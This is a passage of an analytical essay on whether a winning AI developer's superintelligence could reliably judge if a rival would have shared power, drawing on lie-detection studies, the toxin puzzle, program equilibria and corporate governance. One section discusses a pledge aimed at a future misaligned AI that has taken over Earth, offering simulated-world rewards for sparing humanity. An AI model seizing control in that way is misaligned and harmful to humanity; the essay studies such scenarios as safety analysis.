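Looking only for lies would also reward self-deception. If Bob knows that the judge will do this, his best plan is to convince himself that he will share, while taking no steps to make sure he does and avoiding thinking about what winning would be like.

### Whether Bob can mean it

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. The commenter who doubted that Alice can commit in advance to sharing if she wins applied the term to what Alice tells herself.

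The commenter then argued that this also weakens Alice's reason to slow down. She expects a reward from Bob's superintelligence only if it judges that she would have shared. If she doubts that she would, or suspects that someone else will have taken power by then, she should expect an accurate prediction to reflect those doubts. An Alice with a 40% chance of sharing gets 40% of the full reward under Leake's procedure, which may not be enough to justify slowing down.

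The incentive can only work by getting Alice to do something that changes the odds of her keeping the commitment, such as building the instruction into her AI or choosing colleagues who would hold her to it. Saying or resolving that she will keep it isn't enough. The commenter accepts that she has a reason to take such steps.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) raises the harder question of whether a clear-sighted person can even form the intention. A billionaire offers you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable scanner will read your intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money, which will be in your account hours before you are due to drink it.

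You know tonight that by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the million or not, and drinking will only make you ill. You therefore expect not to drink, and it is hard to intend something you expect not to do. Kavka concluded that people can't form an intention just because having it would benefit them. They need a reason to perform the act, and the billionaire rewards only the intention.

If Kavka is right, someone who cares only about results and thinks ahead can't sincerely pledge to share. If Bob cares only about results, his sincerity would then be a slightly bad sign, since it would suggest that he hadn't worked out what he would want after winning.

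Theorists of resolute choice reject Kavka's conclusion. Edward McClennen argued that a rational person can choose the plan that looks best at the outset and then carry it out because she chose it, even if she would choose differently were she deciding afresh. A resolute person intends to drink the toxin, collects the million dollars, drinks and is ill for a day. Someone who reconsiders at every step avoids the illness but doesn't get the money. Michael Bratman objected that in the afternoon the drinker controls only whether she drinks, and that she can see she will regret drinking.

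Gauthier, whose constrained maximisers keep their agreements, later proposed that an agent should carry out such a plan only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never adopted it. The toxin drinker passes this test, because without the plan she wouldn't have the million. Whether Alice passes depends on why Bob slowed down. If he slowed down because he expected her to share, her plan helped her win a safer race, and half of the universe may well be better than the gamble she would otherwise have faced. If he would have slowed down anyway, she would have been better off without the plan, so under Gauthier's test she should keep everything.

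Alice's superintelligence has to find out how Bob reasons, not who is right about rationality. That may be easier, since a resolute man will probably have kept other resolutions that were hard to keep. Unlike the toxin drinker, who wrongs nobody if she pours the toxin away, Bob has made a promise to somebody, and many people would treat that as a reason in itself to share.

### What people can tell from a promise

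People are poor at detecting lies. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of experiments with more than 24,000 judges and found that the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They believed 61% of true statements and 53% of lies, so they were only 1.15 times as likely to believe a true statement as a lie.

People seem to predict someone's choice better when they can talk to that person about it beforehand. In 1993, Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan put 99 students into groups of three and let them talk for half an hour. The students knew that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two, and they could promise whatever they liked. Each player got $2 if both cooperated and $1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got $3 and the other got nothing. Each student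 also predicted what the other two would do.

Overall, 73.7% of the choices were to cooperate. Students' predictions of cooperation were right 80.7% of the time, and their predictions of defection were right 56.8% of the time. With 198 predictions, those percentages give the following counts.

| | Cooperated | Defected |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to cooperate | 130 | 31 |
| Predicted to defect | 16 | 21 |

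The hit rate h is 130 out of 146 (89%), and the false-alarm rate f is 31 out of 52 (60%). So the students approved cooperators about 1.5 times as often as defectors. That ratio is higher than the AI twins' in Park and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma (about 1.1) but lower than the 1.71 that deters faking even when every rival would share.

Later studies found a weaker effect. *We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) reports three more experiments of this kind and combines them with Frank's and two others. It measures accuracy with an odds ratio, the odds of predicting cooperation for a cooperator divided by the odds of predicting it for a defector. A ratio of 1 means the predictions are no better than chance. Frank's counts give about 5.5. The new experiments gave 0.9, 2.2 and 4.0, and the combined figure for all six studies was 2.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.34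 to 3.57. At a ratio of 2.19, judges who approve 60% of defectors, as Frank's students did, would approve about 77% of cooperators, only 1.3 times the rate for defectors.

Some of this shortfall comes from leniency. Sparks and colleagues found that people predicted cooperation too often, and a stricter judge with the same odds ratio would do better on the test that matters to Bob. Suppose that the judge approves only 70% of honest developers. To deter fakers it can then approve at most 41% of them. Judges as perceptive as Frank's students would approve about 30%, which is good enough, but judges with the combined odds ratio would approve about 52%. (This assumes that the odds ratio stays the same when the judge becomes stricter.)

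When a participant announced that they would defect, their partner always predicted it correctly. Sparks and colleagues left these cases out of the analysis because including them would have made people look more perceptive than they are. A participant who plans to cooperate has no reason to announce the opposite. Similarly, if Bob said during the race that he would keep everything, Alice's superintelligence could probably believe him.

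The topic of conversation also seems to matter. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) had 105 students chat for ten minutes without telling them that a prisoner's dilemma would follow. Afterwards, the students couldn't predict one another's choices better than chance. Manson and colleagues point out that announcing the game in advance turns the task into detecting liars. Their conversations were also shorter than Frank's, so the two studies aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that Alice's superintelligence would learn more from one candid discussion of what Bob would do with the universe than from years of small talk.

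Even if people can predict one another's choices better than chance, honesty isn't guaranteed to be the more profitable strategy. In *Altruists with Green Beards* (2005), players again predicted better than chance, yet the selfish ones earned more than those who cooperated on condition that others did. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* considers an evolutionary arms race between skill at reading others and skill at manipulating them, which could end in a standoff or give either skill the advantage. Leake's proposal improves on this situation by giving only the judge superhuman skill.

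### Promises about larger sums

How people behave over a few dollars may reveal little about how an AI developer would behave with vastly more to gain. The British game show *Golden Balls* offers a slightly better comparison. At the end of each episode, two contestants talk and then secretly choose to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, they get half each. If only one steals, that contestant takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything.

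*Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) studied game show episodes in which the jackpots averaged over $20,000. Contestants cooperated surprisingly often over sums that most people would consider serious money but that looked tiny next to the other amounts on the show, which the paper calls the "big peanuts" phenomenon. If it carries over to developers, Bob would be more likely to give up a thousandth of the universe than half of it, even though a thousandth is still an enormous number of galaxies. It would then be easier to believe a pledge to give a small share.

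*Malleable Lies* examines what contestants on a show of this type said before they chose. It starts from the idea that defectors dislike lying outright and so prefer statements they can later interpret as true. A contestant who says "I will split" and then steals has clearly lied. But "I'd be mad to steal" promises nothing, and a contestant who says "I'll split if I can trust you" can later claim that the condition wasn't met. Contestants who made conditional statements or only implied that they would split were in fact less likely to cooperate.

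Leake's procedure is itself conditional, so an honest Bob promises to share with Alice if she would have shared with him. The superintelligence should therefore ignore that condition and look for additional ones, such as "provided that it still seems wise at the time".

Machines can also measure things that a conversation partner can't see. In *Predicting Dishonesty When the Stakes Are High* (2022), people played a trust game in which they could earn up to $530. Nearly all of them promised to cooperate, and about three in ten broke the promise. Among the players who moved first, those who later broke their promise showed more signs of stress while talking, in a hormone and in skin conductance. Physiological measurements predicted with 86% accuracy who would cooperate, while believing every promise would have been right about 70% of the time.

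The stress suggests that many of these people already had some idea of what they were going to do. A developer who makes a pledge years before he could break it is much less likely to have such an idea. If Bob fully expects to keep his word, he has no plan to break it that skin measurements could detect.

### People who misjudge themselves

Sincere mistakes of this kind are common. In *Feeling "holier than thou"*, Epley and Dunning (2000) asked people whether they would do various decent things and whether their peers would. *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) gives the results.

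| | Predicted of themselves | Predicted of peers | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Vote in a presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |

People were fairly realistic about others and much too optimistic about themselves.

These figures give a minimum for the number of people who sincerely expected to follow through but didn't. If 84 people out of 100 expect to cooperate and only 61 do, then at least 23 of the 39 defectors (59%) expected to cooperate. For the daffodils, at least 40 of the 57 people who didn't buy one (70%) had expected to. A perfect lie detector would pass all of these people, assuming they answered honestly. Its ratio would therefore be at most 1.7 for the prisoner's dilemma and 1.4 for the daffodils, well below the 2.4 it needs when half of all rivals would share.

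People in the daffodil study were predicting, not promising, that they would buy a flower for charity, and people may try harder to keep a promise. But a daffodil costs very little, and the temptation to break a commitment about what to do with the universe would be vastly stronger.

People usually mispredict their own behavior because they underestimate how much the situation affects them. Dunning describes an experiment in which a research assistant spills a box of jigsaw pieces. People said they would be about 90% likely to help, whether alone or in a group of three. They expected the rate among other people to fall from 72% when alone to 50% in a group. The actual rate fell from 50% to 23%. So people predicted the effect of a group on others quite well, but assumed it wouldn't affect them.

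Bob would probably make the same mistake about winning. He may know that power changes people and still think it wouldn't change him.

Reputation doesn't always help either. In experiments with American students and Israeli pilots, researchers called the same repeated prisoner's dilemma either the "Wall Street Game" or the "Community Game". The name affected how people played far more than those who knew the players had expected, and the players' reputations didn't predict who would cooperate. Whether Bob would have shared might similarly depend on whether he saw his victory as the end of a competition or the start of a government.

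Some evidence here also favors Leake. In one of the voting studies, people read five facts about a stranger's attitude to the election and then predicted whether the stranger would vote. Their predictions were about as accurate as the strangers' own, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.51. Outsiders can do better when people know each other well and the matter is important to them. For example, roommates and parents predict how long a student's romance will last more accurately than the student does. A superintelligence therefore doesn't have to rely on Bob's opinion of himself, and it could correct for his optimism.

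The right discount for a pledge may vary between developers, so a judge that discounted every pledge equally could be unfair to some of them. At a summer school on Mallorca, children from more individualist countries such as Britain gave away far fewer sweets than they had predicted a week earlier, while those from more collectivist countries such as Spain gave about as many as they had predicted.

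### When a pledge is informative

Bayes' rule gives the value of a pledge. Take the odds that Bob would share, as they stood before he pledged, and multiply them by

(chance that a sharer pledges) ÷ (chance that a reneger pledges).

Suppose that the odds start out even and that 90% of the developers who would share make the pledge.

| Renegers who also pledge | Chance that someone who pledges would share | Chance that someone who stays silent would share |
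|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 70% | 56% | 25% |
| 90% | 50% | 50% |

In the last row the pledge is worthless, even if every sharer who makes it is completely sincere.

Leake's procedure pushes developers towards that row. Before anybody had heard of it, a developer had little to gain by promising to share the universe, so one who planned to keep everything would probably not have bothered. Once developers know that a future superintelligence may give half a universe to people it considers sharers, they all have a reason to pledge. An early pledge is therefore better evidence than a late one, and a private remark is better evidence than a public statement as long as the speaker didn't expect the superintelligence to read the remark.

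Repeating a pledge adds very little evidence. If the first pledge tripled the odds that Bob would share, a second doesn't triple them again, because a man willing to fake the first would also be willing to fake the second. When the pledge comes from a company, the prediction also depends on who will be running the company when it has to keep the pledge.

A pledge is more informative if people who don't mean it would lose more by making it. Suppose Bob builds an instruction to share into his AI and makes it impossible to remove. If he intends to share, he gives up nothing he planned to keep, but if he intends to renege, he would lose half of the universe whenever he won. If sharers and renegers are equally common, and 90% of sharers but only 5% of renegers are willing to do this, a developer who does it is about 95% likely to share. The superintelligence then mostly has to check whether the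 instruction would have worked, rather than judge the developer's character.

One commenter on Leake's post proposed a test that doesn't rely on a pledge. The winner secretly builds up a decisive advantage, waits for the next AI to come along, and watches what it does. Alice could let Bob believe he had won and see whether he shared. She would be observing the behaviour itself, or something close to it, but she would have to delay using her victory. She would also have to hide her advantage from Bob's own superintelligence, which might suspect a test. And if Bob had read the suggestion, he might share just in case.

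### A pledge addressed to a future AI

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi (2024) makes a real pledge of this kind, intended partly for a future AI to read. The roles are different here because a misaligned AI that has taken over has to judge whether humans would have rewarded it for mercy in a history where they had won.

Matolcsi proposes that if humanity builds an aligned superintelligence and spreads through the universe, it should simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI. When a misaligned AI takes over in a simulation, the simulators check whether it leaves the humans unharmed and changes its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. If it does both, it receives ten planets in the real universe. Otherwise, it receives at most a server to run on.

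An AI that takes over the real Earth can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations. By sparing humanity, it gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is a simulation whose creators reward it. An AI that values every planet equally should therefore spare humanity if it thinks the chance of being in such a simulation is above one in eleven, or about 9%.

Matolcsi promises to put a lot of his own resources into this if he lives to see such a future. He says he wrote the post mainly to give the AI evidence, and he thinks it will be "reasonably strong evidence" that civilisations like ours make such commitments.

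Several things count in favour of the post as evidence about Matolcsi himself. It sets out specific rewards, such as two planets for an AI that permanently leaves only some humans alive and free, with a deduction in proportion to how many it kills. Matolcsi admits that the deal is bad for total utilitarians, who want as much total well-being as possible and would rather use the extra planets themselves. A person who only wanted to sound generous might have left that out. He also makes a small promise, to announce within two weeks whether readers have found a serious flaw in the plan, and an AI with access to the comments could check whether he kept it.

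However, someone who didn't intend to pay would have had the same reason to write the post, because the AI will spare the author's life if it believes the post. The author would have to pay only in a different history, where humans have won and he is already safe. This is close to the toxin puzzle, and Matolcsi can't show in advance that he will still want to pay once paying no longer benefits him.

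He does have to sacrifice unusually little. Ten planets out of a large part of the universe are peanuts in the *Golden Balls* sense, and in return he wants something he says he cares about, the survival of people like his friends and their children. I would guess that someone who sincerely wrote such a post is considerably more likely to keep his word than a developer who has promised away half of everything.

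Whether humans would ever pay is a separate question, and the post is only weak evidence about it. People on forums have discussed versions of this idea since at least 2007, so somebody was likely to write such a post either way. Suppose the chance of one appearing is 95% if humans would pay and 80% if they wouldn't. If the post is evidence about nothing else, an AI that began with an 8% credence in being in a paying simulation would raise it to about 9.4%, which is just enough to make it spare humanity. An AI that began at 1% would go up to 1.2% and would not change its plans.

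Matolcsi can reply that the AI needn't believe humanity as a whole is generous, because a few people could provide enough resources. If twenty people make the pledge and each has an independent 10% chance of keeping it, the chance that at least one does is 88%. But their chances probably aren't independent. The same argument might persuade all twenty to use the planets for something else, or they might all live under a government that forbids the simulations. In the extreme case where they all keep the pledge or all break it, the chance is still 10%.

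Nate Soares, whose objections the post answers, suspects that the survivors would find better uses for their resources. Matolcsi responds that people who want to save the losing worlds can do so from their own share, without asking the total utilitarians, and that a future in which nobody was free to do this wouldn't be very glorious. He may be right, but his answer means the AI has to predict not only whether one man will keep his promises but also how a future society will distribute property.

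The AI also has to commit itself early, while it is only just capable of taking over the world, because Matolcsi offers no reward to an AI that first makes itself clever enough to work out whether it is in a simulation. His proposal therefore works only on an AI that decides before it becomes the kind of judge Leake's proposal relies on, one too intelligent for anyone to fool.

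## Handling predictions that depend on each other

Whether Bob would have shared depends partly on what he, or his superintelligence, would have believed about Alice. Alice's superintelligence shares only if it judges that Bob would have shared, and Bob's would have shared only if it judged that Alice would. So neither seems able to make its judgment until the other has.

Let a be the chance that Alice shares if she wins, and b the chance that Bob shares if he wins. If both superintelligences predict perfectly and match the other side, then a = b, and the shared value can be anything from 0 to 100%. So perfect prediction is possible here, but it doesn't determine what Alice should do.

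### Two readings of the procedure

In Leake's wording, the loser's share depends on the probability that both developers "implement this procedure". This could mean only that they slow down and give the AI this instruction, whatever the AI then does with it. Under that reading, Alice's superintelligence can estimate whether Bob would have given the instruction without first working out what Bob's superintelligence would have concluded about her. If implementing the procedure means handing over a share, the problem remains.

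A similar solution exists in program games, where each player submits a computer program that can read the other program's code before choosing for the player. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. It compares texts instead of predicting behaviour, so it can't get stuck in a loop where each program tries to predict the other. If both players submit CliqueBot, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can do better by changing only their own program.

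CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so two CliqueBots will defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python, as Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Alice and Bob could fail in the same way if their instructions differed slightly. Leake's shortest instruction, to maximise the winner's values "as per LDT", brings back the original problem because it contains no shared procedure to look for.

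### Programs that prove things about each other

FairBot, also from Barasz and colleagues, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as it never proves anything false, no opponent can exploit it.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet. One would expect both to defect, because each seems to be waiting for the other to go first. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the FairBots would do, and all of them got it wrong at first, as he did himself.

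The reason is a theorem by the logician Martin Löb about formal systems that can do arithmetic and reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.

This is surprising because it means that a reliable system can't prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if it is provable. Take the false statement that there is a largest prime number. If the system could prove "if it is provable that there is a largest prime, then there is one", then by Löb's theorem it could prove that there is a largest prime, and it wouldn't be reliable.

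For the two FairBots, let P be "both FairBots cooperate".

1. If P is provable, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates.
2. A FairBot that finds such a proof cooperates, so P is true.
3. These two steps use only the programs' code, so the formal system can follow them too. It can therefore prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

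They don't have to be copies of each other. They can use different programming languages and, within limits, even different formal systems.

A real program can't search forever, so Critch limits FairBot to proofs of at most k characters. If k is too small, both programs run out of proofs to check and defect. If both limits are large enough, the programs cooperate, even if the limits differ. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves the result in the proof-checking language Lean.

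Barasz and colleagues also describe PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but it defects against programs that always cooperate. A superintelligence would be acting much like PrudentBot if it refused to reward Bob when he would have shared with anyone.

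FairBot shows that mutual dependence doesn't have to end in deadlock, but its method is hard to apply to Bob. Critch calls reading each other's source code "an extreme scenario for two humans", and nobody can prove from Bob's emails what he would do. A superintelligence built by Bob would have had code, but he never built one. Even with the code, proofs may be infeasible if the opponent is a large neural network, according to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) recounts a 2013 tournament of programs that could read each other's code, in which analysing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it.

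The researcher Daniel Filan suggests in an interview with the game theorist Caspar Oesterheld that the proofs could stand in for well-founded beliefs, but he doesn't know whether anything like Löb's theorem holds for beliefs (Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*). Oesterheld agrees that there is some gap between the mathematics and how it would work in practice.

### Programs that simulate each other

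A simpler idea is to run the other program and copy what it does. If both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that has some small probability, say 5%, of cooperating without simulating its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's response to it and copies that response.

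If two such programs meet, the chain of simulations has a 5% chance of stopping at each level. It takes 19 simulations on average and has about a 0.6% chance of going past 100. The program at the bottom cooperates and each program above copies the one below, so both real players cooperate. If the opponent always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates only 5% of the time. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* proves that a broader class of such programs also halts with probability 1. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) examines how simulation-based programs fare against programs that rely on proofs. According to Oesterheld, the two kinds cooperate with each other.

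The result depends on what the program does when it doesn't look. If it defected in that 5% of cases instead, the defection would travel up the chain in the same way, and both players would defect.

Long chains also magnify mistakes. If each simulation is wrong 5% of the time, two programs with a 5% chance of stopping at each level cooperate only about 67% of the time, just short of the 68% approval rate that honest developers needed in the earlier calculation about deterring racers. Raising the chance of stopping to 20% shortens the chain and increases cooperation to 86%, but each program then also cooperates with a constant defector 24% of the time instead of 10%. Alice's superintelligence may therefore need to be considerably more accurate when Bob's behaviour depends on a prediction of Alice than when it depends only on his character.

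This method requires a simulation of Bob that the superintelligence can run repeatedly, with all the difficulties of simulating a human. It also requires that Bob, or the AI he would have built, would have responded to a forecast of Alice's behaviour by matching it. Oesterheld's program is designed to do that, but Bob might not.

### When only one side can check

In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) consider a case where only one player can simulate the other, and has to pay to do so. In their example, an investor has $100,000, and a company offers to have its AI manage the money. If the AI is honest, the investor and the company split a profit of $50,000, but if it isn't, the company takes the whole $150,000. The investor expects theft, so she declines.

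Now suppose the company shares enough code for the investor to simulate the AI, at a cost of $7,000, and learn whether it will cheat. If the company were always honest, the investor would stop checking to save the $7,000, and the company would then start to cheat. In equilibrium, the company cheats 7% of the time, and the investor checks in five cases out of six and otherwise trusts the company without checking. She gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000, while without simulation both would get nothing.

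Kovařík and colleagues prove that, under minor technical conditions, an equilibrium like this exists whenever simulation is easy enough and lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation. The bad equilibrium can also exist, because the investor has no reason to check if she expects the company to cheat, and the company has no reason to be honest if it expects her to walk away.

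Simulation can also leave both players worse off. In another of their examples, two people could start a profitable business together, and one of them would then protect the profits with a four-letter password. The other wouldn't risk a guess, because a wrong one leads to jail. But if she could easily simulate her partner, she could predict the password and steal the money. Her partner would foresee this and refuse to start the business. Bob might have a similar reason to avoid being too predictable. The records that would convince Alice's superintelligence of his honesty might also reveal his research plans, or the smallest share he would accept, if Alice obtained those records during the race.

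A superintelligence that had already won could presumably afford to check every time, so the $7,000 matters less in Leake's proposal. But the investor profits from finding an honest company, whereas Alice gains nothing from learning that Bob would have shared, so she has a reason to check only if she already has a reason to follow the procedure.

The outcome also depends on what the simulation reveals. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024), the investor learns only how likely the other side's robot is to be honest. In this version, she gains $20,000 if it is honest and loses $100,000 if it cheats, so lending is worthwhile whenever the chance of honesty is above about 83.3%. The owner therefore builds a robot that is honest 83.5% of the time. The investor's expected gain no longer covers the cost of checking,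 so she again declines to lend.

Simulation helps again if she can also choose a safer, less profitable loan. The owner then needs a robot that is honest roughly 88% of the time to get the full loan. Leake's sliding scale has a similar advantage over a yes-or-no verdict, because Bob gains from every increase in his reliability.

### Cooperating with similar players

Alice and Bob might not need to read or simulate each other if they could tell how alike they were. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each player's program receives only one noisy number measuring how different the two programs are.

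One example uses a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Each player picks a threshold, and the measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1. A player cooperates if the measured difference is no higher than their own threshold.

If both players choose a threshold of 1, they always cooperate. Suppose one of them lowers hers to 0.9 so that she can defect more often. She now defects 20% of the time, which raises her average payoff by 0.2. But she has also become less similar to her opponent, who now defects 10% of the time, and this lowers it by 0.3. So neither player wants to lower their threshold.

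But the same noisy signal supports many other equilibria. If both choose 0.5, each cooperates half the time, and neither gains by changing its choice alone. If both choose 0 or less, they always defect.

The paper also reports experiments with neural networks in a more complicated version of the game. In 28 runs, the researchers first trained the networks to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents, which taught them to use information about how similar they were to an opponent. The researchers then trained each network to do as well as possible against its partner. In 26 runs, the networks ended up in a partly cooperative equilibrium. Networks without the preliminary training received the same kind of information but generally ended up defecting.

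Alice and Bob may well be alike, since they run similar companies and have probably read many of the same arguments. But this helps only if the measure of similarity can distinguish someone who would share from someone who is pretending. For equilibria in which players don't randomise, Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game. In a prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Bob could take advantage of Alice if he resembled her in everything except his plans for the universe.

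### A perfect predictor can confirm either outcome

Duclaux and colleagues show that two programs that always defect remain in equilibrium however transparent they are to each other. If Bob reads the code of Alice's program and sees that it will defect whatever happens, he should still defect.

A more trusting rule can make things worse. CupodBot sounds friendlier than FairBot because it cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. But the four steps that lead two FairBots to cooperate also work if P is "both CupodBots defect". With a large enough limit on proof length, each CupodBot proves that the other will defect, so both defect. Filan describes the trick as setting up the good self-fulfilling prophecy instead of the bad one. If Alice and Bob both built superintelligences that worked like these programs, the rule "keep everything unless you can prove the other would have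 shared" would lead both to share, while "share unless you can prove the other would have kept everything" would lead both to keep everything.

Similarly, one commenter on Leake's post argues that the developers, Alice and Bob, will race if they start out believing that the other will punish them for slowing down, or won't reward them enough for it.

In the first invented example of the race, when half the universe is worth 0.8 to Bob, following the procedure earns him 0.16 more than racing if Alice follows it too. It earns him 0.10 less if she races and would keep everything. He should therefore follow it only if he thinks Alice is more than about 38% likely to do so.

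If Alice and Bob both put that chance at 30%, they both race. If one of them then wins, the winner's superintelligence will correctly conclude that the loser didn't comply. If they both put it at 50%, they both slow down, and the winner's superintelligence will correctly conclude that the loser did comply. In both cases, the superintelligence is built too late to affect whether they race or slow down.

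### Disagreeing about the shares

Alice and Bob may both want to cooperate, but on different terms. In program games, a wide range of unequal bargains can be stable. Oesterheld's example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player can either take $1 or give the other $3. In one equilibrium, one player always gives while the other gives only 60% of the time. The first player averages $1.80 and the second $3.40. The first player accepts this because if she submits any other program, the second player's program will always defect, and she will get at most $1.

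The commenter who built the toy model of the race raises the same problem for Leake. In that model everyone dies if both developers race, so if Bob is sure Alice will race, he does better to slow down and accept a small chance of winning. Alice might therefore try to convince him she will race whatever he does. If Bob tries the same thing and neither backs down, they both race and everyone dies.

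Sincere disagreements about fairness could also cause conflict. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AIs each resolve to punish bullies. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Because their standards differ, they go to war when they meet years later.

The two standards can be quite close. Suppose Alice and Bob are deciding how to split the universe, whoever wins, and both get nothing if they can't agree. Alice values her share in proportion to its size, while Bob values his in proportion to the square root of its size. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives Bob a third of the universe. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them the same fraction of their maximum possible gain, so Bob gets about 38%. If Alice insists on the Nash solution and Bob on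 Kalai–Smorodinsky, their demands add up to about 105% of the universe.

According to the post, even clever agents may fail to compromise over such a small gap, because whoever commits first can force the other to adapt, which gives each a reason to commit before thinking it through. Accurate prediction might make this worse, because if Alice knows that Bob's superintelligence will detect how stubborn she really is, she has a reason to become stubborn.

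### What Leake's defenders can reply

Alice and Bob can talk during the race, agree on a procedure and tell each other that they expect it to work. Leake's post could help, because it describes a specific procedure that everyone can read. If each developer knows that the other has read it and finds it persuasive, their estimates of each other could easily rise from 30% to above 38%.

The procedure also reduces what they have to agree on. Alice may think that she would win in three out of four possible histories, while Bob thinks their chances are equal. They don't need to settle this, because the winner's superintelligence will estimate those chances later. They only have to accept the rule that uses the estimate. If the mixture is "threat-resistant", Alice also can't enlarge her share by threatening to race, but Leake doesn't explain how to construct such a mixture.

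Small disagreements about the rule don't have to prevent a deal either. Oesterheld suggests that a player who gets a biased offer could still cooperate somewhat, while punishing the other side just enough to make the bias unprofitable. Suppose Alice thinks Bob should get a third of the universe, and Bob insists on about 38%. Bob values a share at its square root, so a third is worth 0.577 to him and his demand is worth 0.618. If Alice agrees to his demand with 93% probability, his expected value is slightly below 0.577, so he gains nothing by asking for more than she considers fair. But he still gets nearly all of the value she thought he deserved, so he has a good reason to slow down.

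Some theory supports expecting a fair result. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* proves that in certain symmetric games, with a suitable measure of similarity, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff. But Alice and Bob may not be in a symmetric game, since one of them is probably ahead.

All of these replies rely on Alice and Bob communicating before anyone wins, because a superintelligence can enforce their agreement afterwards but can't make one for them retroactively. If they never agree on a rule, Alice's superintelligence will have to guess which rule Bob would have accepted after winning, when he would have had little reason to accept any but his own.

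## Predicting a company rather than a person

Alice and Bob have made every decision themselves so far, but a real Bob would run a company. If it won the race, other people would have to act on his pledge before anything went to Alice's values. Bob might have left by then, the board might refuse, the staff might not carry out the instruction, or a government might have taken control. Alice's superintelligence therefore has to predict what an organisation would do, and Bob's character is only part of the evidence.

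### From one man's pledge to a company's conduct

Suppose that Bob means what he pledged, and that the chances look like this:

- 80% that he, or a successor who agrees with him, still runs the company when it wins
- 80% that the board approves
- 90% that the staff carry out the instruction
- 80% that no government takes control first

If each figure assumes that the earlier steps went well, the chance that all four do is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 46%. Each step is likely to go well, but the company would probably not share. If Bob himself has only an 80% chance of still wanting to share, the overall chance falls to about 37%.

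If the four figures are instead averages over all the ways the company could win, multiplying them is correct only if the steps are independent. Otherwise the answer depends on whether the failures tend to happen together.

| How the failures are related | Chance that the company shares |
|---|---|
| No two ever happen together | 30% |
| Governments step in only where the company would otherwise have shared | 38% |
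| They are independent | 46% |
| A crisis makes all of them more likely | 54% |
| They overlap as much as possible | 80% |

The 54% comes from assuming that half of the possible victories are calm and half happen in a crisis. In a calm victory, the staff always comply and each of the other steps has a 95% chance of going well. In a crisis, the staff have an 80% chance of complying and each of the other steps has a 65% chance of going well. The average for each step is the same as before, but the company shares after 86% of the calm victories and 22% of the crisis ones. The superintelligence should therefore make a separate estimate for each kind of victory and average the results.

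The 38% is also worth taking seriously, because a government might leave a winning company alone until the company tried to give half of the universe to a competitor, especially a foreign one.

All this weakens Bob's incentive to slow down. With a 46% chance of keeping his pledge, he would get 23% of the universe if he lost, instead of half. Slowing down may still be worthwhile, since by the earlier calculation the estimated chance that he would keep his pledge only has to be above about 23% if racers get nothing. Bob can also make the other steps more likely, for example by winning over his directors or choosing a like-minded deputy. If he raised the three 80% figures to 90%, the chance of sharing would be 66%.

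The directors and engineers also need a reason to cooperate. Leake describes two developers, each with one set of values. If only Bob's values count in the mixture, a director gains nothing by voting to share. One commenter on Leake's post doubts that decision-making in AI companies rewards this kind of reasoning, even if the individuals involved would endorse it.

### What a company leaves on record

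A company is easier to predict than a person in some respects. Bob can plan to keep everything without telling anyone, but a company with the same plan has to tell its engineers what to build and its lawyers what to draft. Directors' votes go into the minutes, and staff who dislike a decision complain about it in messages.

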